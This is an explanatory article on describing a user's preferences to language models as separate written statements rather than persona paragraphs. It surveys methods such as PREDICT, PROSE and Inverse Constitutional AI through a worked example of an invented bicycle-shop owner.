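# Describing a user's preferences as separate written statements

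## What is an attribute-level preference statement, and how does it differ from a persona paragraph?

An attribute-level preference statement is a short sentence that records what one user wants for a single attribute of a language model's responses, such as order, length or tone. Two examples are "Put the answer in the first sentence" and "Keep the response under 150 words". A list of these statements forms a profile of the user. A persona paragraph describes the same user in connected prose that is read as a whole. Users can write either kind of profile themselves, but most of the research concerns profiles that a language model writes based on what the user has chosen, edited or written.

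People rarely state their preferences one at a time. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, and a typical description combined several preferences. A single numerical summary of the whole text would have blurred these together, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 to extract the separate topics ("honest", "unbiased", "human-like"), which they called atoms.

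### Why put preferences in words at all?

For decades, personalisation systems did not describe users in words. A recommender system usually represents a customer as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from clicks and ratings. Other systems train a small set of extra model weights for each person. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot read such profiles and that the profiles are meaningless outside the model that produced them, so a music service cannot use what a film service has learned. By contrast, any language model can read a paragraph of English. Training separate weights for every user is also expensive, and *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) points out that this further training can invalidate the safety tests developers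 ran before release.

An older argument for written profiles is user control. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed that recommender systems should rely solely on a written profile, "short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly". They called such a profile scrutable. A user could correct a wrong inference, or write down what she would like to watch in future as opposed to what she has watched so far. They also noted that a longer profile holds more about the person but takes more effort to check. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most work on written profiles in recommendation finds them about as accurate as conventional systems and sometimes better, but their main intended benefit remains transparency.

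A system could also skip the profile and give the model the user's raw history, but the results have been disappointing. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), models that scored responses did worse when given a user's past interactions than when given no user information. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a scoring model did better with a concise summary than with a full list of past choices, especially once the conversation moved to new topics.

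A system can give the text to three kinds of model. A writing model receives it along with the user's request and follows it as an extra instruction. Nam and colleagues gave their summaries to GPT-4o with no further training, and the resulting responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 72% of the time. A judge model is a language model that decides which of two responses the user would prefer, or whether a response fits a given statement. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model an inferred persona for this purpose in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. A reward model gives each response a number that should track how much people, or one person, would like it.

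### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

The usual raw material is the comparison: one piece of evidence in which a person prefers one response to another for the same prompt. To turn comparisons into scores, researchers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

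The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Scores of 7 and 6 therefore give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats choices under this model as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths, and the formula as a useful approximation. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

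With one score per response, the formula has no room for disagreement between users. Nam and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which half the users like to talk about cats and half about dogs. A reward model that knows nothing about the user can do no better than give both kinds of response the same score and predict 50%. The remedy is to let the score depend on a description of the user, z:

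P(A preferred to B, given z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A | z) − r(B | z)))

In earlier work, z was a row of numbers. Nam and colleagues use text instead, which can be either a persona paragraph or a list of statements. The standard test is held-out accuracy. The researcher infers z from some of a user's comparisons, then counts how many of the rest the method predicts correctly.

### One user, written up twice

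Ines is an invented user who runs a bicycle repair shop. She asks an assistant six questions and picks one of two responses to each.

| Ines's question | Response she preferred | Response she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Should I lease or buy a van? | "Buy" in the first sentence; 120 words | "Great question!", then background, then "buy"; 310 words |
| Is this job advert ready to post? | "Not yet: it gives no wage"; 70 words | The same text plus two sentences admiring her writing; 95 words |
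| What will it cost to heat the workshop in January? | "About €12 a day: 40 kWh at €0.30"; 90 words | "Quite a lot, depending on insulation"; 90 words |
| What goes into a VAT return? | 130 words | The same opening, then more detail; 400 words |
| Can I deduct the van's insurance? | "Yes" in the first sentence; 80 words | The same sentences with "yes" at the end; 80 words |
| How do I replace a brake cable? | Every step, with clearances and torques; 280 words | The main steps, no measurements; 120 words |

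A persona paragraph for Ines might read:

> Ines runs a bicycle repair shop and reads answers between jobs, so she wants the conclusion before the reasoning and has no patience for compliments. She usually likes replies under about 150 words, but she will read a longer one when she is about to do a repair herself. Above all, she wants figures she can act on.

The same evidence as four statements:

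1. Put the answer in the first sentence.
2. Keep the response under 150 words.
3. Leave out praise.
4. Give concrete figures.

Neither version follows from the evidence with certainty, because a comparison records which response won but not why. In the van question, the losing response was longer, opened with flattery and held back its recommendation, and any of these could explain why it lost. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which a user who prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" as an answer to what to eat tonight may like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. Having few comparisons makes it worse, and a method often has only 5 to 15 per user. Ines's other choices help, because the responses about the advert, the heating and the insurance each differ in little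 besides one attribute.

The paragraph also describes Ines as reading between jobs, but nothing in her six choices shows this. Writers of connected prose look for a reason that links the facts, and a language model will readily supply one. Some formats even require a reason. For example, Balepur and colleagues had their models write every persona as "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". The list has a different fault, because its sentence about length is wrong for the brake cable, where Ines chose 280 words over 120.

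### What a single statement means

"Keep the response under 150 words" means that Ines prefers a short response to a long one when the two are otherwise similar, not that she prefers any short response to any long one. Such a preference holds *ceteris paribus*, other things being equal. Philosophers worked on this idea from the 1950s, beginning with Sören Halldén and later Georg Henrik von Wright. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant a round table of much the same height, wood and price.

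CP-nets, short for conditional preference networks, give that idea a formal shape. Take one attribute with values x₁ and x₂, and let y₁ and y₂ be any two settings of all the other attributes. The attribute is preferentially independent of the rest if

x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂.

For Ines, this would mean that she prefers short responses to long ones whether or not they include figures. If this is true, a system can learn her preference about length once and apply it everywhere, and a plain list loses nothing in this respect.

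### The case for the list

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) describes three advantages of splitting a description into parts. One is that each part can be tested separately. "Write a playful tweet with emojis" is a compound preference, a single sentence that joins several attributes. If a user's past tweets are playful but contain no emojis, a judge model that checks the whole sentence can't give a clear answer, and a system that then drops the sentence loses the playfulness too. If the preferences are written as separate statements, the judge can check "Leave out praise" on its own against each of Ines's six choices.

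Separate statements can also be corrected one at a time. When the brake-cable choice casts doubt on the length limit, Ines or the system can delete or amend that line without changing the other three. In the persona paragraph, the remark about length depends on the remarks about figures and repairs, so whoever changes it has to reread the rest.

The remaining advantage is coverage. If each of n statements is either on or off, the list can describe 2^n different users, so Ines's four statements cover 16 and ten would cover 1,024. (*PREDICT* gives nine for three components, but on-or-off components give eight.) Prose can describe any of those users too, but the list requires less evidence, because a system that can recognise ten preferences separately can serve a user whose combination it has never seen. Some combinations are useless in practice. When the same group built a later set of test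 users for *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), they tried to avoid contradictory pairs such as emojis with a formal tone.

### The case for the paragraph

Suppose the assistant can give Ines either a short response without figures or a long one with them. Her list favours short responses and favours figures, but it does not rank these two preferences. Boutilier and colleagues note that, in general, separate *ceteris paribus* statements "do not imply a stance on specific value tradeoffs". Her two statements make a short response with figures the best case and a long one without figures the worst, but they leave the two mixed cases unranked. The persona paragraph ranks them with the words "above all". A list needs an addition, such as a weight for each statement, to do the same.

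Exceptions are easier to fit in. CP-nets allow conditional statements, and the standard example is a diner who wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Ines's list could likewise say "under 150 words, unless she has asked for repair instructions". But a preference can depend on several attributes at once. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, the diner wears a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match in colour and a white one if they differ. A preference that depends on two attributes with two values each requires a table of four rows, and one that depends on k such attributes requires 2^k rows, which brings back the growth the list was meant to avoid. A conditional statement is also harder to test, because the evidence must include both situations.

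A persona paragraph can also link traits. If Ines really does read between jobs, a model can guess at preferences that no comparison has tested, perhaps that she'd like steps she can find again at a glance. If the guess about her day is wrong, it misleads the model on several attributes at once. *PREDICT* favours splitting preferences into separate statements, but concedes that this may keep a model from using "more complex, multi-faceted preferences".

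A system can use both forms at different stages. Liu and colleagues found that a model asked to summarise a user's history without constraints tended to write something generic or too focused on one aspect of the user. To build their training data, they had a model write several narrow summaries, each meant to explain one later choice, and discarded those that failed to predict it. A strong model then merged the remaining summaries into one holistic description.

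### From user edits to today's assistants

These methods descend directly from 2024 work by Gao and colleagues, which is now dated, since it ran on GPT-4 and its users were simulated. Their framework, PRELUDE, starts from the observation that people who dislike a draft often just fix it. The researchers measured the size of each fix as the number of tokens (word fragments) inserted, deleted or replaced, and the assistant is meant to keep the total low.

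For each new document, their method, CIPHER, finds the most similar earlier documents and has a language model condense the preferences stored with them into one description, which goes into the prompt for the draft. If the user then edits the draft heavily, the model writes a new description that explains the edits, and CIPHER stores it for later use. Over 200 rounds, with GPT-4 simulating a user whose hidden preferences varied by type of document, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. In a small human evaluation, a majority of seven evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the best rival method in 11 of 15 pairs.

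CIPHER still combined several preferences in one description. A typical one, "Concise, conversational, whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", contains five preferences that the system stored and retrieved as a unit. Later the same year, *PREDICT* split such phrases into separate preferences.

Some consumer assistants now store memory in a form closer to separate statements and others in a form closer to a persona paragraph, though these memories hold facts about users as well as preferences. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* describes a memory that Claude saves as individual topics during a chat. Since August 2026 users have been able to view it "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI moved ChatGPT from a list of saved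 notes towards a profile that the system revises in the background and shows as an editable summary. OpenAI said the old notes went stale and could contradict one another, as quoted by the technology site Thurrott. The newer profile is harder to audit, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

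## How are statements drawn from a user's own writing and refined with each new example?

A user's own writing is richer evidence than her choice between two drafts, because it shows the result she wanted, not just which draft she preferred. A system can learn from it by trying to write the same text using the statements it already has about her, comparing its version with hers, and revising the statements to reduce the differences. PREDICT, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed at Apple and published in October 2024, repeats these steps in a loop.

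### The PREDICT loop

Suppose Ines wants an assistant to write to her customers the way she does. She has just sent this email:

> Hi Tom, bike's ready. New chain and a brake adjustment, €38. Open till six.

PREDICT takes the same facts and goes through six steps.

1. **Retrieve.** It finds up to five similar emails from the past and collects the statements it stored with them. A language model condenses these into one list without duplicates. For a new user the list is empty.
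2. **Draft.** The model writes a candidate text, its own version of the email, from the current list. With an empty list it might begin "Dear Tom, I hope you are well. I am pleased to let you know that your bicycle is ready for collection."
3. **Revise.** The model reads both emails and changes the statements to explain the difference. The prompt tells it to make as few changes as possible and not to soften statements already on the list. Here it might add "Write brief, informal emails without pleasantries".
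4. **Split.** The model breaks this compound preference into "Keep emails brief", "Use an informal tone" and "Leave out pleasantries".
5. **Repeat.** It drafts the email again from the new list and returns to step 3, for at most three revisions per example.
6. **Check.** A judge model compares each statement with Ines's related emails. PREDICT deletes the statements that fail and stores the rest with the new email.

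The fresh draft in step 5 tests the preference statements. If "Leave out pleasantries" produces an email with no greeting, comparing it with the user's "Hi Tom" reveals the mistake, and the next revision can correct it. PREDICT stops early if the draft matches the user's text, but two people hardly ever write the same email word for word, so with prose it will usually make all three revisions.

A draft can also fail to match the user's preferences because the writing model did not follow a correct statement. The loop does not distinguish this from an error in the statement, so it may rewrite a correct one. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ignore rules they have been given, using 29 checks based on real corrections to coding assistants. Six models satisfied an average of 32% of the checks without access to the users' rules, and only 55% when given all of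 them.

### The consistency check

Each revision is based on a single email, so it easily produces statements that hold only for that email. To find these, PREDICT gives the judge model one statement and one of the user's texts, and has it score whether the text confirms or contradicts the statement, from −2 (strongly contradicts) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly confirms). PREDICT deletes a statement if its mean score is below 0.25, but only after at least two examples, in case the judge made a mistake.

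| Statement about Ines's emails | Scores | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the price | +2, 0, −1 | 0.33 | Kept |
| Mention the closing time | +1, −1 | 0 | Dropped |
| Apologise if the repair is late | +1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | Dropped |

Because the threshold is above zero, a statement needs positive support to be kept, and a preference that rarely applies may not get enough. Only one of Ines's five emails was about a late repair, and the judge found only a mild apology in it. A score of +2 for that email would have raised the mean to 0.4, enough to keep the statement.

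### PROSE moves the split to the end

Unlike its predecessor, PROSE, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, splits the preferences only after revision. For each example, it revises one connected description up to five times, stopping early if a revision changes nothing. It then splits every version of the description into parts, pools them, checks each part against the user's earlier texts and stores those that pass, so a good statement from the second revision can be kept even if the fourth revision garbled it. For the next task, PROSE retrieves up to three similar examples and condenses their stored parts into a description again.

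The researchers tuned the threshold for each model, choosing 0.25 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.5 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 0.75 for Qwen2.5 72B. "State the price", with its mean of 0.33, would be kept only at the 0.25 threshold.

One published log shows how PROSE revises a description. The user's hidden preferences were a third-person narrative, rhetorical questions, words in capitals and the style of a tweet. PROSE's first description included the rhetorical questions and the capitals, along with "include symbols or emojis". The third revision changed this to "limit symbols or emojis", the fourth to "incorporate emojis for emphasis" and the fifth to "use fewer emojis for emphasis". The user had no preference about emojis apart from the tweet style, so the model was adjusting a detail to fit its latest draft. After five revisions, PROSE still had not found the preference for third-person narrative.

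### The PLUME test

To test both methods, the researchers built a benchmark called PLUME (Preference Learning from User Memos and Emails). It uses the same kinds of articles and notes as PRELUDE, the 2024 framework in which a simulated user edits the assistant's drafts, but changes how the user responds and scores the result differently.

Counting edits proved a poor measure of style. The researchers asked GPT-4o for two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence on the same subject. The first haiku was 16 edits away from the sentence but 17 from the other haiku. Editing an assistant's draft can also influence what the user writes. In another demonstration, the assistant wrongly wrote its hot-dog summary as questions and answers. A simulated user who wanted a text for young children simplified the words but kept the questions, so a system learning from those edits would have wrongly inferred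 that the user preferred that format. In PLUME, the user therefore writes every text from scratch.

GPT-4o plays the users, of whom five write summaries and four write emails. Each has four hidden preferences and provides five examples. One email writer is sarcastic, exaggerates, keeps an informal tone and writes in the third person. The researchers chose preferences that a model would not follow by default and tried to keep them from overlapping.

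The main measure is a per-component score. A judge model, again GPT-4o, rates how clearly the assistant's text shows each of the user's k true preferences, and the test averages the ratings:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k, where each s is between −2 and +2.

An email that is clearly sarcastic (+2), somewhat exaggerated (+1), clearly informal (+2) and wrongly in the first person (−2) scores 0.75. To validate the measure, the researchers gave assistants every possible subset of the true preferences and checked whether assistants with more accurate preferences scored higher. Preference accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the per-component score but only −0.11 with the edit count, for which a perfect measure would have given −1.

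### What refinement contributed

Raw scores are hard to interpret, so the researchers placed them on a scale from 0, for an assistant with no preferences, to 100, for one that had the user's true preferences. The results for PROSE are averages over four models.

| Version | Per-component score | Position on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0 |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40 |
| One inference from the user's text alone | 0.65 | 58 |
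| The same, with one draft for comparison | 0.76 | 62 |
| Up to five revisions against that one draft | 0.98 | 70 |
| Full PROSE, with a new draft after each revision | 1.07 | 73 |
| Full PROSE without the consistency check | 1.02 | 71 |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 100 |

Refinement added 14.8 points in total. Giving the model a draft to compare with the user's text added 3.8, and testing each new description in a new draft added only 3.2. More than half the gain, 7.8 points, came from repeated revision using the same pair of texts. Refinement helped the weakest of the four models most, adding about 21 points for Qwen2.5 7B compared with 11 for GPT-4o.

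Most of PROSE's 33-point lead over CIPHER, the earlier method that infers preferences in a single step, came from better-worded prompts. A single-step version that worked like CIPHER but used PROSE's prompts scored 0.74, about 21 points above CIPHER. Refinement and checking together added the other 12 points or so.

For PREDICT, refinement added 9.0 points on average. The gain was about 17 points for summaries, 3 for emails, and 7.5 for a simple game in which a simulated user collects objects of favourite shapes and colours on a five-by-five grid.

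Better writing did not mean a more accurate description of the user's preferences. A judge model rated the similarity between the inferred and true preferences from 0 to 4. PROSE's descriptions averaged 1.49, between "slightly" and "moderately" similar, and CIPHER's averaged 1.46 in its better setting. A list of emojis, hashtags and ampersands can make a model write something like a tweet even if no statement in the list mentions tweets. This may be good enough for imitation, but a user who read the list would not find her actual preference there.

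### Why pruning mattered so little

In PROSE, the consistency check added only 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error because the scores with and without the check (1.07 and 1.02) each have a standard error of 0.05 or more. GPT-4o mini's summaries even scored slightly lower with the check. In PREDICT, the check added 1.6 to 7.0 points, depending on the task.

The researchers read the logs and found that the check did remove bad statements, but most of these were harmless and few contradicted a true preference. Some described what the model would do anyway, such as "be concise and direct". Others applied to only one passage, such as "include personal details about characters", and had no effect when the next article had no characters.

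PLUME's measure would also miss much of the harm done by false statements. It scores only the user's true preferences, so an unwanted habit lowers the score only if it interferes with a wanted one. If a false statement makes every email to Ines's customers end with a proverb, the emails can still get full scores for tone and length.

The check occasionally deletes a useful statement. For a user who liked rhetorical questions, PROSE inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly". The user's texts were full of them, so the judge rejected the statement because of the word "sparingly". Removing that word would have made the statement correct, but the check can only keep or delete a statement, not edit it.

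Checking mattered far more in an experiment on assistants that make bookings and control household devices. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) studies requests that leave out details. If a user has chosen cheap restaurants, free attractions and compact cars, the assistant should infer that she wants an economy flight. The paper's method, PREFINE, keeps one written hypothesis about the user. After each session, a model proposes a new version and a verifier tests it against the entire history. The verifier returns the new version with feedback or accepts it into the memory.

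The score is F1, which falls when the assistant fills in a detail wrongly or leaves one out. An assistant that read the full history scored 44.8. An unverified hypothesis scored 43.8, and five unverified revisions lowered the score to 42.1. With verification, five revisions scored 64.0 and ten scored 61.8.

These results conflict with PROSE's less than they seem to. Each revision in PROSE starts from a comparison between a draft and the user's own text, so refinement already tests the description against evidence before the final check. When Yoon and colleagues removed the verifier, their model had no verdict to guide its revisions. The scoring probably matters too, because a false belief about price leads to a wrong booking, which F1 penalises. PLUME's results may therefore understate how much checking helps assistants that act on a user's behalf.

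### Cost, and what people made of the results

The full method used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens and 6.07 times as many generated tokens as the single-step version. These figures are best read as rough, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the same ones for PREDICT and PROSE, although PROSE allows five revisions instead of three. Checking can account for much of the added token use, since ten statements and five examples require fifty calls to the judge model. The finished description takes about a tenth of the prompt tokens that the user's raw examples would.

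Sixteen people also compared pairs of texts produced by different methods. Each comparison had 20 pairs, from five runs for each of four simulated users (two for summaries and two for emails). On average, participants preferred PROSE to CIPHER 91.8% of the time and to raw examples alone 69.4% of the time. But in both comparisons, PROSE's prompt included the user's raw examples as well as the description. Participants were also judging how well the texts suited the simulated users' preferences, not their own.

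Real users may be harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked both GPT-4o and human participants to edit summaries for a particular audience. One of their learning methods kept a running list of written preferences, and another showed the model earlier edits. With simulated users, both methods needed only one example to beat an assistant that learned nothing, but then stopped improving.

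For human users, showing earlier edits brought no significant improvement. The running list did, but all eight people in that group seemed to have only deleted sentences, and the researchers doubted that the method caused the improvement. The human sample was also small, with 30 people left after many exclusions. Still, the difference between people and GPT-4o makes sense, because GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent, which makes its preferences easier to infer. The preferences of PLUME's users, which include rhyming and relentless sarcasm, are even more extreme.

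The same experiment produced a true but useless statement. The model noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded neither the old length nor the new one, and the next summaries were no shorter. PREDICT and PROSE call for statements in the imperative, which at least turns a remark about the past into an instruction. A specific limit, such as "Keep it under 90 words", would be better still because a judge can check whether a summary meets it.

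### Adding, merging and retiring statements

PREDICT adds statements by revision, removes them by checking, and merges them before each new task. Merging partly undoes the splitting, because combining "Keep emails brief" with "Leave out pleasantries" creates a compound preference again. The merging prompt includes an instruction to keep the distinct intent of each statement clear, which is meant to prevent this. *Pulse* (2026) describes a memory for assistants on long projects. The memory merges only equivalent records and keeps the source and date of each so that a later step can trace them.

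Other systems give each statement a degree of confidence that can rise or fall. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) infers separate propositions from what happens on a user's screen. A language model gives each proposition a confidence score and a decay score from 1 to 10. The decay score accounts for how some propositions, such as "User is eating ice cream", go out of date sooner than others, such as that the user is a doctoral student.

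Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTree*, turn this into an explicit rule. Their system stores single observations at the bottom of a tree, recurring patterns in the middle and lasting claims about the person at the top. When a new observation arrives, a model labels it as supporting a pattern, conflicting with it or unrelated to it. The system then updates the pattern's log-odds L, a measure of confidence:

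L_new = L_base + (L_old − L_base) × e^(−λΔt) + w

Here w is positive for support and negative for conflict, Δt is the time since the last update, and λ sets how fast confidence returns to its starting level L_base when no evidence arrives. The logistic function, also used in the Bradley–Terry formula, converts L into a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose "Use an informal tone" has L = 2, or 88% confidence, and three conflicting emails arrive close together, each with w = −1. The first lowers confidence to 73%, the second to 50% and the third to 27%.

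From time to time the system merges compatible patterns and deletes weak ones. A pattern can contribute to a lasting claim only if it has high confidence, enough supporting observations and a long enough time span. Deleting a claim leaves the well-supported patterns beneath it in place, so removing a mistaken generalisation about Ines's character would not remove her preference for short emails. Across six benchmarks and three models, Hou and colleagues' system ranked first in 12 of 18 results. Their ablations link this performance to the tree structure and the evidence retrieval method, but provide little evidence about the update rule itself.

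### When new evidence contradicts old

Ines has always opened her emails with greetings like "Hi Tom", but yesterday she wrote "Dear Mr Byrne". One email isn't enough to tell whether she has changed her style, made an exception, or begun to write formally to one kind of customer.

The simplest policy is to replace a statement whenever new evidence contradicts it. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model keeps notes on the criticism it receives and overwrites any that later criticism contradicts, for example replacing "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy". This is reasonable when a user has explicitly corrected the assistant, but with Ines's email it would discard years of evidence because of one greeting.

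PREDICT favours older evidence. Its check relies on a user's preferences staying the same in similar contexts and over a reasonable period. If the latest email produces the statement "Use a formal tone", the judge compares it with earlier emails, nearly all of them informal, and the statement fails. If each formal email scores +2 and each informal one −2, the statement passes only when at least three of the five retrieved emails are formal, which gives a mean of at least 0.4. Until then, PREDICT will keep deleting the statement, even though Ines may now prefer a formal tone.

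*SAGER* (2026), a recommendation system, prompts a model to identify which existing preferences a new choice reinforces or weakens and which new ones it reveals. The model may weaken a preference only when the choice clearly contradicts it, and may not infer that a user wants to avoid something merely because she passed over it once. These rules protect the profile from accidental choices but make the system slower to learn when a user's taste changes.

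It is better to check first whether the two pieces of evidence conflict. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) files each fact under a subject, a relation and a scope, and lets a new fact replace an old one only if all three match. A user who turns down a course, for example, may still want to learn the skill it teaches. *Weaver* (2026) adds that evidence against a conclusion can undermine it without establishing the opposite. "Dear Mr Byrne" is a reason to doubt that Ines is always informal, but the statement "Use a formal tone" would need its own evidence. If she is formal only with business customers, both statements are true, but each needs a condition saying when it applies.

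Explicit corrections are easier to handle, because the user says what should change. *Pulse* links each new record to the one it replaces, so the assistant uses the current version but keeps the history. It files temporary choices with the tasks they belonged to. Zhou and colleagues have a model work out the scope, conditions and exceptions of each correction before it reuses, revises, replaces or adds a rule. The model does not store instructions meant for a single task, and it removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. In tests with simulated users, their assistants violated the users' preferences less often than assistants with four other set-ups, including one with no memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, the violation rate was 39%, against 82% for the best alternative. But their system also checks the assistant's work against the rules as it goes, so the improvement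 can't all be attributed to careful updating.

Few tests measure the updating decision on its own. *AlpsBench* (2026) comes close. It gives an assistant its stored memories and a new dialogue, then compares its decisions to retain, add or modify a memory with human annotations. Yoon and colleagues mixed competing choices into nearly half of their users' histories, and every method they tried did worse on those. But in all of their histories, the choices that fitted the true preference outnumbered those that didn't, and the preference never changed. An assistant that always followed the majority of the evidence would do well under those conditions, but would be slow to notice if Ines really had stopped using "Hi Tom".

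## How can statements be recovered when the only evidence is which of two answers a person chose?

A user who picks one of two responses may have wanted neither, and any difference between them could be a reason for her choice. In the question about the van, the response Ines chose was shorter, recommended buying in the first sentence, and had no praise, no background and no exclamation mark. Any one of these five differences, or any combination of them, could explain her choice, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations. This count assumes that she disliked none of the differences, but she may like background and have chosen the response despite the lack of it.

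Further comparisons narrow the field. Both answers about heating had 90 words, so length can't explain that choice. But if two attributes always move together, no number of comparisons will separate them. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its attributes, and let dᵢ be the difference between responses A and B on attribute i. The difference in scores, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability, is then

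r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

If d₁ and d₂ are equal in every pair, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the prediction. For example, if the shorter response is always the one without background, a user who cares only about brevity and one who dislikes only background will make the same choices.

An attribute can match Ines's choices by chance. If it has nothing to do with her taste and favours one response or the other at random, it has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six of her choices. A system that searches 42 such attributes has a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

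People use background knowledge to judge which explanation of a choice is more likely. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, but nothing in a Bradley–Terry model fitted to embeddings favours one explanation over the other. Language models have learned much of this background knowledge, so they can propose sensible reasons for a choice.

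Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much attributes overlap. On their scale, 1 means an attribute varies independently of the others and 0 means the others predict it completely. Attributes of films, wines and moral dilemmas averaged between 0.84 and 0.90. Attributes of chatbot responses, such as conciseness, structure and depth, averaged 0.54, so it is much harder to tell which of them a person cared about.

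### A model can explain either choice

Balepur and colleagues tested how well language models explain choices, using pairs of responses from four datasets in which people had marked one response as better. For each pair, nine models described a user who would prefer the chosen response and a user who would prefer the rejected one. GPT-4o read each description and guessed which response that user would pick. With descriptions from Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model, GPT-4o guessed correctly 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only about 6 points lower for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

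A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence about a particular user, because the same model would have written one nearly as convincing if she had chosen the other response. The 91% also measures only whether a description is enough to predict the choice, and a description based on any of the 31 sets of reasons for the van answer could be enough.

Three PhD students who rated 80 of the descriptions found those for both chosen and rejected responses plausible, but thought the ones for rejected responses would fit somewhat fewer people. When two reasons explain a choice equally well, a system could therefore pick the more common one, which is usually the better guess. But a system that always does this will describe everyone as an average user, which defeats the purpose of personalisation.

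Pooling the explanations was more informative, because it revealed patterns that no single pair could have established. In one dataset of advice questions, words such as "meticulous" were typical of descriptions of chosen responses, and "to-the-point" was typical of descriptions of rejected ones, which suggests that the annotators favoured detail.

### Proposing principles and testing them

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this kind of pooling. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and find at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

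A model first looks at one comparison at a time and proposes several principles that would explain it. Many are near-duplicates, so the method clusters them by embedding similarity and keeps one at random from each cluster. A judge model then applies every remaining principle to every comparison and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. The method drops principles that don't help, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

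Applied to Ines's six choices, the test might give these results:

| Select the response that… | Right | Wrong | Not relevant | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is shorter | 3 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| contains no praise | 2 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| answers in the first sentence | 2 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| gives concrete figures | 2 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| has no exclamation marks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| covers the subject more fully | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

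The test removes the last principle, which a model could easily have proposed after seeing the brake-cable choice, but keeps the one about exclamation marks. That principle is relevant to one comparison in six, or 17%, which is above the 10% threshold. The threshold excludes almost nothing when there are so few comparisons.

When Findeis and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, leaving out the testing and filtering hurt the results most. The consistency check in PROSE mattered far less, but PROSE has already revised its descriptions several times before that check. In Findeis and colleagues' method, each principle is proposed from one comparison, and the test is the first time it is checked against the others.

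The best evidence that the recovered principles carry information comes from a test with reversed labels. The researchers took human choices from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They inferred principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. On the original labels, the principles brought no improvement because GPT-4o's choices already matched the majority's preferences. Similarly, a statement about Ines can improve a judge model's predictions only where her preferences differ from what the model would have predicted without it.

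Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on single annotators. They picked two people with differing preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. One had made 9 choices and the other 12, and the method wrote three principles for each. Each list helped GPT-4o reproduce the choices of the person it described, but did not transfer well to the other person. There were too few choices to set any aside for testing, so the experiment shows that three principles can summarise a small set of choices, but not that they can predict new ones.

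A list of statements that reproduces a person's choices may not contain their reasons. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and they do not claim that the annotators followed the principles the method found.

### Rewriting the principles

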